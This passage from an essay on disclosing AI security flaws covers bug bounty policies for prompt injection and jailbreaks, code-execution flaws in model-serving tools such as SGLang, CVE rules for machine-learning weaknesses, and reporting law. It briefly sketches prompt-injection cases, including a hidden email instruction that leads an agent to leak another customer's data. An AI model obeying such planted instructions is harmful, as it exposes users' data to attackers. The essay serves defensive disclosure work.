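These rates are based on small counts. The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection, for example, comes from 14 mentions in a sample of 264 companies. But the pattern makes sense. Companies accept a flaw more readily when the policy describes it by the damage to security than when it describes it by the method or by what the model wrote. A hidden instruction in an email that makes an agent reveal another customer's data could be classed as either "access to data" or "prompt injection", so a finder would do well to mention the stolen data in the first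 line of the report.

A further 115 companies had a channel for reporting flaws but no AI-specific rules. These companies may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but repaired a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The platforms that host 49 of these companies' policies also let finders choose AI categories when they submit a report. Only seven companies in the whole sample explicitly refused all reports of AI flaws.

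The study's history of policy changes is less reliable. Piao and colleagues used archived web pages to find 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025. They say the work-management company Asana accepted reports of prompt injection as early as 2020, giving the month as June in one place and March in another. But the term only came into use in September 2022, so the date is probably wrong. This weakens their argument that companies responded faster to prompt injection than to older attacks such as model extraction.

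### Paying for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept reports of ordinary software flaws, but their policies, as collected by Piao and colleagues, treated jailbreaks differently. OpenAI declared problems with what its models say "strictly out of scope" for its bounty, explaining that they are not separate vulnerabilities it can fix directly and that they often take substantial research to solve. People could still report them through another channel, without payment. Anthropic asked for reports on the safety of its models and expanded its bounty to cover ways around their safeguards.

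Google excluded jailbreaks from its main programme because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely, but ran a separate programme for abuse. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Google defined four categories of prompt attack and accepted three of them in its programme for AI vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's reasoning fits a model's learned behaviour, while Anthropic's fits the filters and other safeguards around a model, which a company can improve one attack at a time. A bounty for jailbreaks therefore makes most sense if the company states exactly what the safeguard should prevent, so that both sides can tell whether the finder succeeded. Microsoft instead excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users, according to Cattell and colleagues.

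Companies that accept reports of AI flaws seem to take them about as seriously as other flaws, judging by what they pay. Of 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same prices as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaw.

### Is loading a model the same as running a program?

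vLLM's security policy refers readers to PyTorch's for advice on handling models safely. PyTorch's policy treats models as programs and compares running an untrusted model to running untrusted code. On this view, a person who opens a stranger's pickle file and finds that it deletes their documents has made a mistake, but PyTorch has worked as designed.

Ji'an Zhou objected that PyTorch had described `weights_only` as safe. That objection is compatible with this rule. A project can decline to protect people who run untrusted code, but if it offers a setting meant to protect them, a failure of that setting is a vulnerability. The same reasoning applies to vLLM's `trust_remote_code`.

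CVE-2026-7304, which Antiproof found in SGLang, is harder to classify. It concerns an option that lets clients send a Python function to adjust how the model chooses its next word. SGLang loads the function without checking it, so a client can make the server run any code. The maintainers could argue that the option exists to run clients' code and is off by default. But Antiproof points out that SGLang's documentation recommends turning it on for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. Operators who follow that advice may not realise that it gives every client control of the server, which is a good reason to count the flaw as a vulnerability.

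The 2020 CVE rules that Spring and colleagues quote settle only some of these disputes. If a product's owner considers something a vulnerability, it must count as one. If the owner disagrees, a numbering authority may still assign a CVE number, and should if it decides that the problem breaks the product's security policy. If a project has no clear security policy, the decision depends largely on the authority's judgment.

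### Giving an algorithm a CVE number

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning itself received CVE numbers. Their main example was a note CERT/CC had published on gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. An attacker can make a classifier trained this way give whatever answer the attacker wants by slightly changing the input.

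MD5, an old method of computing fingerprints of files, set a precedent. It has a CVE number because attackers can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Under the 2020 rules, a flaw in a method gets a single number if nobody can use the method securely, however many products use the method. Nobody knew how to make gradient descent secure against these attacks, so every affected system would share one number.

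The severity score would also be 10.0, the maximum, even with no loss of confidentiality. CVSS scores are based on a reasonable worst case, and an algorithm has no fixed use that would limit the damage. The researchers assumed that an attacker could strike over a network, without an account or anyone's help, and cause a self-driving car to crash. They thought the result revealed more about CVSS than about gradient descent.

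In a second version of the thought experiment, each trained model received its own CVE number. An imagined example involved two well-known image models that fail to detect a person wearing a T-shirt with a certain pattern. Numbering individual models would allow more useful advice, such as adding infrared cameras, because patterns that fool those are much harder to make. But every known model was vulnerable to some attack of this kind, so every published model would have an open CVE, and researchers might stop sharing their models. The estimate of at most several hundred new numbers a year also looks too low now that vLLM alone supports over 1,000 architectures.

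The main argument for giving CVE numbers to flaws in machine learning methods is that security teams organise their work around these numbers and may overlook a problem without one. The numbers might also persuade machine learning researchers, who usually publish attacks without warning anyone, to adopt some of the habits of coordinated disclosure. The drawback is that many organisations require staff to fix every known CVE promptly, and staff cannot fix a flaw that comes from gradient descent itself.

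CERT/CC's analysts disagreed about whether the flaw should get a CVE number. It seemed to qualify under the letter of the rules, but several analysts thought it belonged in the CWE, the catalogue of weakness types, and the paper makes no final recommendation. MITRE has since added prompt injection to the CWE. It seems better to list a weakness that many systems share and no one can fully repair there, and to assign CVE numbers for the particular products where it lets an attacker do damage.

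### Judging a model by its documentation

Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, for failures, such as bias, that are not security vulnerabilities. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would state both in a model card, which describes what a model is for and where it fails.

A finder would submit sample inputs and outputs and explain which statement in the card they contradict. The developer could accept the report, ask for more data, or reject it. The finder could appeal a rejection to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data from the developer. A program would rerun accepted samples on later versions of the model to check that the flaw had not come back.

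The process has to deal with statistics because people expect models to make some mistakes. One of the paper's examples is a card that promises a malware detector will miss 10% of malicious files. Suppose that a finder tests 200 randomly chosen malicious files and the detector misses 40. The expected number is 20, and chance would normally move it by only about

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2.

Forty misses is nearly five times that distance from the expected number, so the promise is almost certainly false. But if the finder had picked the files because they expected the detector to miss them, 40 misses would prove nothing about the rate. The misses might still reveal a reliable way to evade the detector, which Cattell and colleagues consider more useful to report than a list of errors.

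The proposal's weakness is that the developer writes the standard by which others judge its model. Cattell and colleagues contrast the detailed card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse card for a Mistral model, which would be unsuitable for the process. Developers that promise less are less likely to break a promise, so the process could punish the more open company. Cattell and colleagues suggest expanding the card to cover any use that becomes common, but someone would have to measure how people use the model and decide what counts as common.

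A company can change a model that runs on its own servers without telling anyone, and someone who has found a flaw in it may then be unable to reproduce the flaw. Cattell and colleagues planned a trial of the process at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, with model cards, an independent panel and public data.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE's database of attacks on AI had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that the channels existed. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs a separate report to each company, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that companies pass reports on to competitors.

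FLARE-AI, the group's open-source tool, replaces these forms with one. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the tool refers those finders to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. For other flaws, it shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. The finder can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, databases and coordinators, and the tool keeps no copy by default.

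The group consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found. These sessions improved the wording, but they did not measure whether the form leads people to report more flaws or companies to repair them faster.

The group also warns that collecting reports in one system could attract attackers looking for unrepaired flaws, and that large companies are better equipped than small ones to process reports automatically. Another risk is that the form could send one AI-written report of an invented flaw to 20 recipients and waste the time of all 20. The tool would need some way to limit such reports before it became popular.

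A better form would help people who don't know where to send a report, but it would have done little for those who reported SGLang's flaws, because they contacted the maintainers and got no answer.

### Reporting duties in law

European law is beginning to make some reporting compulsory. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of software products to have a process for coordinated disclosure. Under the Act's timetable, its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

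These deadlines apply only to vulnerabilities that somebody is actively exploiting, so a company doesn't have to report every flaw a researcher sends it. The reports could still reveal attacks that victims and vendors would otherwise keep quiet about, though they go to national computer security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which need not involve a software flaw. FLARE-AI does not produce reports in the form regulators require.

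The Cyber Resilience Act puts its main duties on companies that sell products, while open-source projects that nobody sells have lighter duties or none. SGLang's maintainers may therefore have no legal duty to answer CERT/CC. But a company that sells a product containing SGLang would have to warn the authorities within a day of learning that attackers were exploiting one of these flaws in the product, even if SGLang's maintainers had not yet released a fix.
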